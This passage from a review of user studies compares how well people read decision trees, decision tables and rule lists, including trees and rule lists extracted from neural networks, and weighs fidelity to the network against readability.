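*Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes another experiment that favoured trees, by Subramanian and colleagues in 1992. Participants simulated investment strategies from rules shown as either a tree or a table, and the tree supported their decisions better. Yuan and colleagues also report that structured text beat trees in the 1986 experiments for finding the conditions for an action, but the 1986 paper's abstract ranks trees first.

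In a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, students judged the output of several algorithms that learn trees or rules. The survey used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns pairwise comparisons into an overall ranking. Students judged trees more understandable than rules. On at least one of the two data sets, they also judged more complex models less understandable.

In an experiment with DEX, a program for building expert systems, *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* compared tables of rules, decision trees, three-dimensional graphs and the weights of individual criteria. Trees also did well here, with a marked advantage over the other formats on seven-point scales for comprehensibility, clarity and difficulty.

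Results on other tasks have favoured tables. Auditors can check a program by feeding it invented test cases, and *Decision Trees Versus Decision Tables for Audit Test Data Design* reports an experiment on designing such cases with each format. It found some support for tables and called for a replication. In *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables*, Halverson (1993) followed 30 undergraduates who wrote expert systems over eight weeks. After four weeks, their decision tables covered the possible cases significantly more consistently than their if-then rules did.

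| Experiment | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huysmans and colleagues | Answer questions about a finished model | Correctness, time, confidence, vote | Tables best |
| Vessey and Weber, taxonomizing | Write down logic from a description | Errors, time | Trees, then structured English, then tables |
| Vessey and Weber, sequencing | Turn finished logic into code | Errors, time | Trees and structured English tied, tables last |
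| Subramanian and colleagues | Simulate investment strategies | Quality of decisions | Trees better than tables |
| Allahyari and Lavesson | Judge models | Ranking by understandability | Trees better than rules |
| DEX experiment | Judge displays of a knowledge base | Ratings | Trees best |
| Audit experiment | Design test cases | Quality of the test cases | Some support for tables |
| Halverson | Write an expert system | Consistent coverage of cases | Tables better than rules |

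### Why the results disagree

Vessey later developed the theory of cognitive fit, best known from a 1991 analysis of research on graphs and tables. According to this theory, people do better when information comes in the form their task requires, because they don't have to convert it first. For example, a graph is better for spotting a trend, and a table of numbers is better for finding an exact value.

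Cognitive fit explains several of these results. A programmer has to decide which condition the program should test first. Trees and structured English already give an order, but a programmer who starts from a table has to work one out from the columns, which takes time and can lead to errors. An auditor who designs test cases wants to cover every relevant combination of conditions, and a table lists these side by side. That layout would also have helped Halverson's students notice the cases they had missed.

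Differences in task can't fully explain the conflicting results. Simulating an investment strategy means applying rules to a situation, much as classifying a case does. Yet Subramanian and colleagues found trees better for the simulation, while Huysmans and colleagues found tables better for a set of tasks that included classification. The 2011 experiment also tested directly whether performance depended on the fit between format and task, and found only limited evidence that it did.

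Differences between the tables could explain some of this. If the columns are in lexicographic order, a reader working down from the top row always has a single block of neighbouring columns left, whereas in random order the remaining columns are scattered. An applicant for the lender's loan fits exactly one column either way, but the ordered table takes less searching. If a table is not single-hit, the reader also has to check whether a second column fits and what to do if it disagrees with the first. All of these are called decision tables, so a poor result for one kind doesn't show how well readers would do with another.

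Trees can also differ in how many branches each question has. Huysmans and colleagues used binary trees, which need two questions to separate three values of a condition, while their tables could show all three in one row. A tree with three-way questions might have done better, although readers in the 2016 survey were evenly divided on whether they preferred such trees.

The effect of training is harder to assess. Vessey and Weber's participants studied computing and were probably used to nested conditions, which could have given trees and structured English an advantage. The students in the 2011 experiment had little experience of any of the formats. This would fit a pattern in which tables suit beginners and trees suit programmers, but the two experiments also used different tasks, which could equally explain the pattern. An experiment would have to give beginners and programmers the same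 questions in each format to separate the two explanations.

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different measures and compared different formats. Allahyari and Lavesson's students compared only trees with rules, so tables could still be better than both. They also judged models from different algorithms, which probably differed in content as well as format. The design paper for *Comprehensibility of classification trees* suggests that the trees in that survey were simple and may have lost some approval because they contradicted what the students knew. If so, the students were partly rating whether they believed a model.

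*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) shows how much people's preference for a form can differ from their performance with it. It tested four ways of presenting two models, one for loans and one for online fraud. The most complex was a monomial, which multiplies powers of the features together. The others were a directional rule and two forms that award points, similar to the oblique rule for the lending policy. Participants had to say how a given condition on a feature affected the prediction, and 92% to 100% of their answers were correct for every form.

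Their preferences were much less uniform:

| Preferred in practice | Finance and risk professionals | AI and machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Point-based forms | 29% | 72% |
| Monomial | 14% | 10% |

If only one profession had been surveyed, the recommended format would thus have depended on which one, although everyone understood all the formats almost equally well on this test. But the test was easy, because a reader of a points system can see whether a feature raises or lowers the score without adding anything up. The results therefore don't show that people could calculate a prediction as reliably or notice that a past default always outweighs everything else.

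The task and the kind of table together most likely explain why Huysmans and colleagues disagree with Vessey and Weber. Both studies measured performance, so a difference between ratings and performance can't be the reason. In the 2011 experiment, the participants' votes also agreed with their performance. The evidence for tables is strongest when an inexperienced reader answers questions about a finished model. Trees have better support when someone has to write the logic down or turn it into a procedure.

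This provides little evidence about large models. A 2013 position paper by Freitas, which the same design paper summarises, argues that trees have the advantage of being graphical and hierarchical and of letting a reader consider each branch independently. A table lacks these properties but has aligned rows and columns. With many conditions, the reader of a table has to follow one column past a long series of dashes, while in a tree they read only the questions on one path. Above some size, tables could therefore lose their advantage to trees.

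### Lining up the conditions of a rule set

*RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a tool for displaying rules as a matrix, points out that earlier studies had always shown rules as plain text. A table lines up all its conditions on the same feature, while in plain text the same feature can appear anywhere in a line. If readers do better with a table than with plain-text rules, the reason could be this alignment rather than how the table organises the logic.

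Yuan and colleagues tested alignment separately, with the same rules in every version. They recruited 338 people from the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and divided them into four groups. The 18 rules covered 8 features, with at most 3 conditions per rule. Each condition used the values low, medium or high, and each rule predicted a high or low risk of disease.

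One group read the rules as ordinary text. A second group saw the same text in a grid, with one column for each feature. A third group saw the grid with small coloured cells instead of words, and a fourth saw both cells and words. In all four versions, the rules that predicted high risk came first.

The rules came from diabetes data, but participants in a pilot study had guessed answers by intuition and paid little attention to the rules. The researchers therefore replaced features such as age with the names of minerals and invented a disease. Participants watched a four-minute video and had to pass a quiz before they could start. They then answered two kinds of scored questions, five of each.

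In the prediction task, participants found the rules that matched a person with, for example, a high calcium value and gave the most common outcome among those rules. In the characterisation task, they started from an outcome and looked for its typical conditions, such as the most common magnesium value among the rules that predict high risk. With plain text, participants took about 40 seconds on average to answer either kind of question. The table shows how each of the other versions differed from plain text.

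| Version | Prediction: time | Prediction: correct answers | Characterisation: time | Characterisation: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned words | −18.4 s | +3 points | −7.4 s | no change |
| Aligned cells | −19.4 s | +2 points | −11.5 s | −2 points |
| Aligned words and cells | −18.6 s | +2 points | −9.9 s | +1 point |

The results cover the 303 people who remained after the researchers excluded those who did not finish or who answered unusually fast or slowly. In the prediction task, alignment alone cut reading time by almost half, and replacing the aligned words with coloured cells saved only about one more second. In the characterisation task, the same replacement saved about four seconds. No group saw coloured cells without alignment, so the experiment did not measure the effect of the cells alone.

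Correctness barely changed. In the prediction task it was close to 100% in every group, a ceiling effect like the one in the 2016 tree survey. Readers of the aligned versions were slightly more confident in that task, although Yuan and colleagues had expected readers to feel most confident with plain text because it is familiar.

The result for effort is unclear. The shorter account of the experiment, *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), defines the scale as 1 (high effort) to 5 (low effort). Readers of the aligned words scored 0.27 points lower than readers of plain text, which means more effort on that scale, but the paper reports it as less effort.

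The questions suited decision tables particularly well. To find the most common outcome among all matching rules, a reader has to check the whole set, which in a table means scanning a single column. The task also differed somewhat from using the model, since participants knew only one or two values for a person and counted the rules that matched. A loan officer with a complete application might save less time by using a table.

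The aligned rules look much like a decision table turned on its side, with one rule per row. The layout saved time even though it lacks the single-hit property, since several rows can fit the same person. Alignment could therefore explain some of the advantage that tables had over propositional rules in 2011, and a model builder could get part of that advantage by printing an extracted rule set as a grid, without converting it to a table.

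The grid needs more space, and Yuan and colleagues warn that individual rules may become harder to read when their conditions are far apart. With 18 rules and 8 features, the grid has 144 condition cells, and at least 90 are empty because no rule has more than 3 conditions. With 50 features and equally short rules, at least 94% of the grid would be empty, and the reader would have to follow each row across the blank cells.

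## Tests on models extracted from neural networks and other black boxes

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers wrote by hand or learned directly from data. An extracted model adds another source of error because it can disagree with the network it was extracted from. A loan officer can follow an extracted tree perfectly and still misjudge what the network would decide for some applicants. A larger tree can copy the network more closely, but the officer may make more mistakes reading it.

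The most detailed evidence on extracted models comes from three studies, published in 2017, 2018 and 2021. The 2021 study also tested a way to make trees easier to read without making them much smaller.

### How Trepan Reloaded chooses its questions

Confalonieri and colleagues suspected that readers would find a tree easier to understand if its questions used more general concepts, so they modified Trepan to build such trees and named the new version Trepan Reloaded. It uses an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. In their loan ontology, for example, "male" and "female" come under "gender", which comes under "quality".

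In their account, the original Trepan picks the question with the highest information gain. For a feature X and a set of cases S, this is

IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) × H(Sⱼ)

where H is entropy and Sⱼ is the group of cases with the j-th value of X. With two classes, entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a group that contains only one class. A question that splits an even mixture of approvals and refusals into two pure groups therefore has a gain of 1.

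Trepan Reloaded reduces this gain for specific concepts:

- IC(X) = 1 − log c(X) / log C
- IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X, S)

C is the number of concepts in the ontology, and c(X) is the number of concepts at or below X. Information content (IC) is high for specific concepts and low for general ones. The counts include a formal "empty" concept at the bottom of the ontology, so a concept X with nothing else below it has c(X) = 2.

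In the paper's 13-concept excerpt from the loan ontology, a concept with nothing below it has an IC of 0.73, so it keeps 27% of its gain. Gender has a c of 4 and an IC of 0.46, so it keeps 54%. Suppose marital status, which has nothing below it, has a gain of 0.15 and gender has a gain of 0.10. The original Trepan would split on marital status. Trepan Reloaded would split on gender, because gender's reduced gain is 0.054 and marital status's is 0.041.

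Trepan Reloaded gives features missing from the ontology a gain of zero, so they can never appear in the tree. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education. One of the small loan trees left out both and split on gender first.

An auditor could easily misread such a tree. Gender may come first because it is a general concept, even if the network relies more on something else, and credit history may be missing from the tree even if the network uses it. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that extracted trees can help people find bias, such as gender bias, but the original Trepan seems safer for that purpose because it chooses questions without the ontology.

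### Twelve trees and 63 readers

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on heart-disease data and another on loan data. They extracted twelve trees, using each version of Trepan to produce a small, a medium and a large tree from each network. Small trees had up to 10 internal nodes, medium trees 11 to 20, and large trees 21 to 30. A binary tree with 30 internal nodes has 31 leaves, almost three times as many as the largest tree in the 2016 survey had.

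The 63 volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. They were well educated, with 28 holding a PhD, and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees. After everyone watched a short video about decision trees, 34 worked with the loan trees and 29 with the heart-disease trees.

In the classification task, participants used a tree to classify a case. In the inspection task, they judged a statement such as "You are a male; your level of education affects your eligibility for a loan." Judging it requires checking every branch that a man could reach. In the "empowerment" task, they read about someone the tree had refused and said what that person could do to change the outcome. Participants did the first two tasks with all six trees for their subject, but the third with only one tree from each version of Trepan.

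| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| Classification | Mean time | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Classification | Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.38 | 4.56 |
| Classification | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| Inspection | Mean time | 28.4 s | 21.3 s |
| Inspection | Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 4.36 |
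| Inspection | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| Empowerment | Mean time | 117.5 s | 57.8 s |

The ontology trees did better on every measure. The mean times probably exaggerate the difference, because a few very slow answers can raise a mean a lot. In the classification task with the original Trepan, the standard deviation was 65 seconds, above the mean of 43. Confalonieri and colleagues also analysed the logarithms of the times, which gives slow answers less weight, and still found that people read the ontology trees faster.

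The study used regression models that allowed for differences between participants to separate the effect of the ontology from that of size. It measured size with its complexity score, which combines leaves and branches. In the classification and inspection tasks, people made more mistakes with more complex trees (p = 0.0005), took longer over them and rated them harder to understand (both p < 0.0001). Unlike the 2016 survey, this study found that size clearly affected correctness, perhaps because its trees were larger and its questions harder.

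Complexity slowed people down more in the inspection task than in the classification task, as expected if inspection involves more of the tree. The published p-value for this difference is 0.0044, but the F-statistic printed with it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-value implies. Complexity also affected confidence most in the inspection task, and the evidence for that is much stronger.

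The benefit of the ontology did not depend significantly on tree size. The ontology trees had slightly lower complexity scores, by 0.10 points for heart disease and 0.26 for loans, but the regressions controlled for this.

The improvement must therefore come from something other than size, though not necessarily from the generality of the concepts. The trees from the two versions of Trepan used different features, some of which may have been more familiar. Some statements may also have been easier to check against an ontology tree. For example, if a statement concerned education, a reader of an ontology loan tree only had to notice that education wasn't in the tree.

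The empowerment task comes closest to what a refused applicant would want to know. Participants answered it correctly less than half the time with the original Trepan, even though most could classify a case. The ontology clearly improved correctness only for loans, although it generally shortened response times.

Participants also directly compared pairs of trees of the same size. They preferred the ontology trees when both trees were small or medium, but for large trees the preference was clear only for loans.

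Better readability cost little fidelity:

| Data | Accuracy of network | Accuracy, Trepan | Accuracy, Trepan Reloaded | Fidelity, Trepan | Fidelity, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.65% | 86.02% | 82.80% | 89.25% | 88.17% |
| Loans | 85.98% | 82.43% | 80.87% | 92.75% | 92.64% |

The heart-disease figures for the trees are consistent with a test set of 93 patients. If so, the loss of fidelity amounts to one patient. For loans, fidelity fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point. These results are good, but they depend on two ontologies that the researchers built themselves. Fidelity could fall much further with an ontology that lacks the features a network mainly relies on.

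### A 31-node tree against a shorter rule list

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) compared two models extracted from the same random forest, which predicted whether patients had a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. One was a binary tree with 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 leaves), about half the size of the largest trees in the 2021 study. The other was a rule list with far fewer parts.

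The readers were 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. They answered five questions about each model and could skip a question if they had no answer after one or two minutes. One question asked how the model would classify otherwise healthy patients above a certain age. Another asked which group of patients a hospital should target with a programme to help smokers quit. Bastani and colleagues changed the possible answers to suit each model, so that exactly one was correct.

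Overall, the students did significantly better with the tree than with the list (p = 0.02). The clearest example is a question about patients who take arthritis medication. Only the first three lines of the rule list matter for these patients, and about 30 of the 46 students (65%) worked this out. About 42 (91%) correctly answered the corresponding question about the tree.

The reader has to infer from a line such as "if there is a past default, refuse" that the later lines can no longer apply. In a tree, the irrelevant questions are visibly on other branches, which probably made the larger model easier here.

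The list's format was probably familiar, since it looked like a short computer program and all the students knew how to program. But the tree appeared as a diagram and the list as text, which may have made the tree easier to understand. Readers in the 2016 survey strongly preferred a drawn tree to a text version. A fairer test of structure would also print the tree as text or draw the list as a chain.

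The same students answered three questions about models of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The models this time were a 15-node tree and a rule set, and the difference between them was not significant. The tree's advantage was therefore clearest over a rule list, in which the order of the rules matters.

Bastani and colleagues then checked whether a correct answer about the extracted model was also true of the black box. For a question about patients over a certain age, they generated many artificial patients of that age, ran them through the forest and took its most common prediction. They could check four of the five diabetes questions this way. The tree's answers agreed with the forest on all four, and the list's answers agreed on three. All the answers about the pole-balancing controller agreed with the original.

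This check deserves wider use, but a difference of one question is weak evidence about which format is more faithful. The comparison also concerns groups of patients, and a tree can correctly show what the forest predicts for most patients over 50 but still disagree with it about many individuals.

A physician also used the tree to find a serious problem. In one part, the tree classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes. A plausible explanation was that patients with any diagnosis had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The data supported this, because patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one.

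A doctor who relied on the forest might therefore stop preventive care for people who still needed it. The students' scores don't measure how many of them would have noticed this fault, and an interview with one physician can't establish how often an extracted tree helps someone discover such a fault.

The study's results come from one randomly chosen tree, and another run of the algorithm on the same forest might have produced a tree that was easier or harder to read. With 2,000 artificial patients per split, pairs of trees extracted from the same forest had the same question at only 52% of corresponding nodes. With 20,000 patients per split, the figure rose to 67%.

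### Twenty rules from a network

In *RuleMatrix*, Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) tested an interactive display of a rule list extracted from a neural network. The display lays out rules much like the aligned rules in the 2021 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, but also shows how many cases each rule covers, how often the rule agrees with the network and how often the network is wrong on those cases.

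The network predicted diabetes and had two hidden layers of 20 units each. The list extracted from it had 20 rules with one to three conditions each. Nine people aged 22 to 30 took a 15-minute tutorial, explored the display for five minutes and then did each task twice.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Match a rule to its description in words | 16 of 18 |
| Find out which of several rules is in the list | 18 of 18 |
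| Choose the rule that represents the network most reliably | 17 of 18 |
| Choose the rule that covers the most data | 17 of 18 |
| Choose the rule under which the network is most likely to be wrong | 17 of 18 |
| Predict the network's output for a case | 18 of 18 |
| Name the rule behind that prediction | 17 of 18 |

Participants took just under 15 minutes on average. Both mistakes in the first task came from reading an inequality backwards in the written descriptions.

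These scores show that the participants could operate the display, but no comparison group read the same rules as plain text. The two prediction tasks are especially hard to interpret because the display can compute the network's prediction for a case and highlight the rule that applies. If this function was available during the test, participants didn't have to read the rules. Ming and colleagues designed the display for experts in fields such as health care and acknowledge that these experts still need to test it. Six of the nine participants were graduate students in computer science.

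The study's most useful idea is to report each rule's fidelity, because a model with high overall fidelity can still contain a rule that rarely agrees with the network. Nearly all participants could identify the most reliable rule, so readers can apparently use this information.

### Is the copy easier to read than the network?

Unlike these three studies, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Slack, Friedler and colleagues, asked people to read the black box itself. It used decision trees, logistic regression models (which add up weighted features) and tiny neural networks. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition question and said they had fully tried to answer correctly.

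The researchers trained all three types of model on the same artificial data, with features named only by letters. Each participant worked out one model's output for a given input, worked it out again after one input value had changed slightly, and then repeated both steps with the other two types. For the networks and regression models, forms guided participants through the arithmetic.

| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
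|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give about 50% on either question. Trees were clearly easier than networks, even though the networks had only a few hidden units. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network. The trees were not extracted from the networks, but the result supports the basic reason for extraction.

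*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) supports the same conclusion. Its method trains a tree with techniques designed for neural networks and then converts it into an ordinary tree or rule list. Participants used the tree and the rule list faster than a simplified network and rated them more usable. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up if required to use it.

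The best format for an extracted model may depend on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted what a software agent would do next, using a tree, a program or a description in words. On average they predicted best with the tree, but those with little experience of computing did significantly better with one version of the written description than with the tree. Most readers in the three main studies had a university education, and many had technical training, so the general public might score lower.

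### When a more faithful tree helps less

In *RuleMatrix*, the rule lists generally became more faithful but much longer as the algorithm used more artificial cases. More complicated networks were harder to copy. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, average fidelity was 96.4% for networks with one hidden layer, 92.1% with two and 89.1% with four. Ming and colleagues recommend adding artificial cases until fidelity is good enough or the list exceeds an acceptable length, such as 60 rules.

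Where to stop depends on how much extra length costs the reader. Let F be the fidelity of a tree and R the share of cases that a reader classifies correctly according to the tree. With two classes, the reader's answer matches the network in two situations. Either the tree agrees with the network and the reader reads it correctly, or the tree disagrees and the reader happens to misread it. If misreadings and disagreements are independent, the chance of a match is

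P = F × R + (1 − F) × (1 − R)

The following figures are invented. Suppose a lender can choose between a small tree and a larger, more faithful one:

| | Fidelity F | Reading correctness R | Match with network P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.836 + 0.006 = 0.842 |
| Large tree | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.816 + 0.006 = 0.822 |

The larger tree agrees with the network on an additional 8% of all cases, but readers using it match the network slightly less often than readers using the smaller tree. Occasional mistakes in following the tree would be enough to cause this. A reader with a 1% chance of taking the wrong branch at each question will follow a path of 5 questions correctly 95% of the time, but a path of 16 questions only 85% of the time.

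A small change in the reader's skill can change the result. If R for the larger tree were 0.88 instead of 0.85, its P would be 0.850, and it would be the better choice. The two trees are equally good when the larger tree's R is about 0.872. A lender who knows only the fidelity and the number of leaves can't tell which tree is better, because R has to be measured by testing readers.

The independence assumption also matters, because readers might make most of their mistakes on unusual applicants, who may also be the ones on whom the tree and the network disagree. If misreadings and disagreements overlapped as much as possible, P would be 0.93 for the small tree and 0.89 for the large one. If they never overlapped, P would be 0.83 and 0.81. The small tree has the higher P in both cases, but the amount of overlap can change P more than the choice of tree does.

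A match that results from two errors is also luck and doesn't show understanding. Such matches are rarer with more than two classes, because a misreading can lead to a third answer.

In the 2021 results, fidelity averaged over the two subjects was about 91.0% for Trepan and 90.4% for Trepan Reloaded, and readers classified 87% and 94% of cases correctly. If errors were independent, the formula implies that readers would have matched the network on roughly 80% of cases with the original trees and 86% with the ontology trees. This supports the view of Confalonieri and colleagues that easier reading can more than make up for a small loss of fidelity, at least for classifying cases.

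The formula assumes that people follow the extracted model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested a different kind of explanation, which highlights the parts of an input that matter most for a prediction. Explanations that were more correct did not necessarily help people predict the model's output. According to the paper, participants may have learned to associate the shape under the highlighted part with a class without fully grasping the rule behind it. Readers of an extracted tree could similarly rely on what they already know about loans, and extra fidelity would then help them less than the formula implies.

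An auditor, who needs the copy to reproduce the network's faults, might still prefer the larger tree despite the extra reading mistakes.

### Do large trees defeat readers?

Many researchers assume that a faithful tree soon becomes too large to read. *RuleMatrix* gives a tree with over 100 nodes as an example of a model that is hardly easy to understand. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *DeforestVis*, describe trees extracted from image-recognition networks as "too vast to parse", with hundreds of levels in one case. They propose a weighted vote of many one-question trees instead. Neither paper tested the large trees on readers.

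The evidence shows that people understand larger trees less well, but that their understanding does not collapse for trees with up to about 30 internal nodes. In the 2021 study, readers of the original Trepan's trees classified 87% of cases correctly and judged 78% of statements correctly. These averages include small and medium trees, so the scores for the large trees were probably lower. The score on the empowerment task was worse, at 49%, but that task did not compare trees of different sizes, so size may not be the reason.

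Slack and colleagues provide some evidence on longer paths, because they let their trees grow without a depth limit. In their example tree, one input reaches a leaf after 5 questions and another after 10. Their proxy metric was the number of operations a computer performs to classify an input. A tree takes three operations per question plus two at the end, so these inputs need 17 and 32. People took longer and made more mistakes as this number rose, though the increase in mistakes was clear only for trees.

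The 77% average for these trees is well below the 97.6% for the classify task in the 2016 survey. Path length is one possible reason. Other possible reasons are that the 2019 readers came from an online platform, saw only one tree each and had to compare numbers with thresholds for features with no meaning.

Slack and colleagues also suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. A path through a tree would need about 33 questions to exceed that number. But the 100-operation figure can't serve as a limit for trees, because it comes from their largest neural networks, where the operations include multiplying decimals. Slack and colleagues also say that the networks, rather than the number of operations, may have caused the difficulty.

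Most of the data in that experiment also had slanted class boundaries, which ordinary trees approximate poorly. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of the boundary y = x. A tree that can only compare one feature at a time with a threshold has to approximate this line with many small steps. The paper argues that a person learns no more from the resulting rules than from a network's weights.

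The 2019 results contradict this for tracing a single case, since people did much better with the trees than with the networks. The argument is more convincing for seeing the overall pattern, because a reader could trace every case correctly and never notice that the tree only checks which of two numbers is larger. Such a tree would be hard to understand as a whole even if its fidelity were perfect.

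A large tree can also have short paths. In a complete binary tree with 256 leaves, classifying a case takes only 8 of the 255 questions. Given a clear drawing or a program that shows one question at a time, many people could probably use such a tree to classify an applicant. Working out whether anyone with a past default can get a loan might mean searching dozens of branches. The claim that large trees are too hard for readers is therefore plausible for questions about the whole tree, but it is an extrapolation, because no reading test described here used a tree close to that size. The claim is doubtful for tracing one case, unless the path is long.

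Interactive tools may help readers understand more complex models. In the user study for *VisRuler* (2021), a tool for exploring rules from large collections of decision trees, participants watched an 18-minute video and then spent about six minutes on each of the two questions that took longest. Nearly all their answers were correct.

*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) tested whether people could extract information from rules arranged as a tree with aligned features. According to Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, its participants almost always looked at no more than two conditions at a time. People who do this can answer questions about parts of a large model but may miss a pattern that involves three or four conditions.

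No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested larger trees, although a small one could easily have been missed. Researchers still set size limits by convention. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), which replaces the simple threshold at each node with a curve the reader has to look up, limits its trees to a depth of six, following earlier work. *Literati* (2026), which builds the same kind of tree, argues that a smaller model gives people a feasible chance of reconstructing its predictions. With two branches per node, a tree of depth six can have up to 63 internal nodes, about twice as many as the largest trees that Confalonieri and colleagues tested. Each of these nodes also takes more effort to read than a simple threshold.

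## Familiar content, plausibility and misplaced confidence

Reading tests measure whether people can follow a model, but a person who has to work with one will also ask whether it makes sense. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, printed a rule list for dementia screening that an algorithm had learned from 300 patient records:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, **normal**.
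2. Else, if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite an address and is over 86, **normal**.
3. Else, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, **normal**.
4. Else, **impaired**.

Most people could easily apply this list of rules. But under the first two, failures on a memory test are signs of health, which no neurologist would believe.

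Being able to apply a model, finding it believable and being willing to use it are three different things. A loan officer may find it believable that applicants from a certain district default more often, and still refuse to use a rule about districts because it is unfair. If a survey only asks how understandable or how good a model is, the rating can reflect any of the three. Pazzani and colleagues, for example, write that the odd rules reduce comprehensibility, but they describe a conflict with medical knowledge.

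### Models too simple to accept

In his 2013 position paper, Freitas argues against using size as the only criterion of comprehensibility, partly because size measures a model's form, not its content. No experiment is needed to show this, since the dementia list would have the same number of rules and conditions if its first rule made medical sense. He also argues that a model can be too simple for experts to accept, and that algorithms should produce models consistent with what experts know about the direction of an effect. Those two claims depend on how people react, and there is some data on both.

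The evidence on models that are too simple comes mostly from medicine. In Kononenko's 1993 study, doctors rejected a tree algorithm's rules as too short and preferred explanations that weighted every attribute and sorted the attributes into those for and against the diagnosis. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, also cites work from 2003 in which medical experts found rules more plausible when they included additional typical features of the disease. A short rule may be enough to tell two groups apart and still leave out most of what an expert associates with them, just as having a trunk identifies an elephant but leaves out its size, tusks and ears.

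The 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson suggests that prior knowledge affects whether people find larger or smaller models more understandable. Its 100 students judged models on two subjects. They found the larger models more understandable for labour contracts, which the researchers expected them to know something about, but preferred the smaller ones for contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. Prior knowledge is a reasonable explanation, but the survey used only one data set of each kind, so any other difference between the two could also explain the result.

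### Rules that contradict what experts know

Under a monotonicity constraint, raising a value can push the prediction in only one direction. In dementia screening, for example, more mistakes should never count as evidence that a patient is normal. Pazzani and colleagues built an expert's expectations of this kind into their algorithm, which then ignored any condition that contradicted them.

They compared the two versions on 50 random divisions of the data. Without constraints, the average rule list had 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 pointed in the wrong direction, and was 90.6% accurate. With constraints, it had 4.30 conditions, none in the wrong direction, and was 90.7% accurate. The constraints therefore did not reduce accuracy and hardly shortened the lists.

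Before the algorithm trimmed them, the unconstrained lists averaged 18.63 conditions, 12.13 of which contradicted medical knowledge. Trimming removed most of those 12.13, but nearly half of the conditions that remained still contradicted medical knowledge.

Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why such conditions appear. An algorithm chooses the later conditions of a rule using the few remaining cases, where chance patterns are common. Several conditions may also separate the cases equally well, and the algorithm does not favour the one that a doctor would find sensible. Murphy and Pazzani had earlier found more than 25,000 decision trees that all fitted the same 20 examples.

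In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), the same three researchers then learned rules with and without constraints from two medical data sets, one on screening for dementia and one on the risk of intellectual disability, and asked experts how willing they would be to use each rule in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the rules learned with constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others. The study measures willingness directly, but it doesn't show that the experts would have applied the constrained rules faster or with fewer mistakes.

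The case for constraints is weaker when the model is a copy of a black box. Trepan uses artificial cases, so a strange condition in the extracted tree is less likely to be a chance pattern in a small sample and may reflect something the network does. In the 2017 study by Bastani and colleagues, the physician questioned the diabetes tree because one branch conflicted with medical knowledge. If a constraint had removed that branch, the tree would have been more believable, but the fault would have been harder to find.

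### Are shorter rules more believable?

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find short rules more plausible than long ones. They generated pairs of rules, one short and one long, from data on traffic accidents, the quality of living in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The two rules in each pair covered about the same number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule listed four properties of its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

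Over five experiments, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgments about which of two rules was more plausible. Participants came from an online platform and lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. They answered on a five-level scale, from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. The researchers chose topics where lay readers could understand a rule but not reliably tell whether it was true.

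The results in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* are about whether people find rules believable, because the instructions described a plausible rule as one that seems reasonable or likely to be true. The paper defines plausibility differently, as the likelihood that a user accepts a model, which sounds like willingness to use it.

The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) between people's preference for a rule and its extra length.

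| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation with length | After a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) | – |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) | – |
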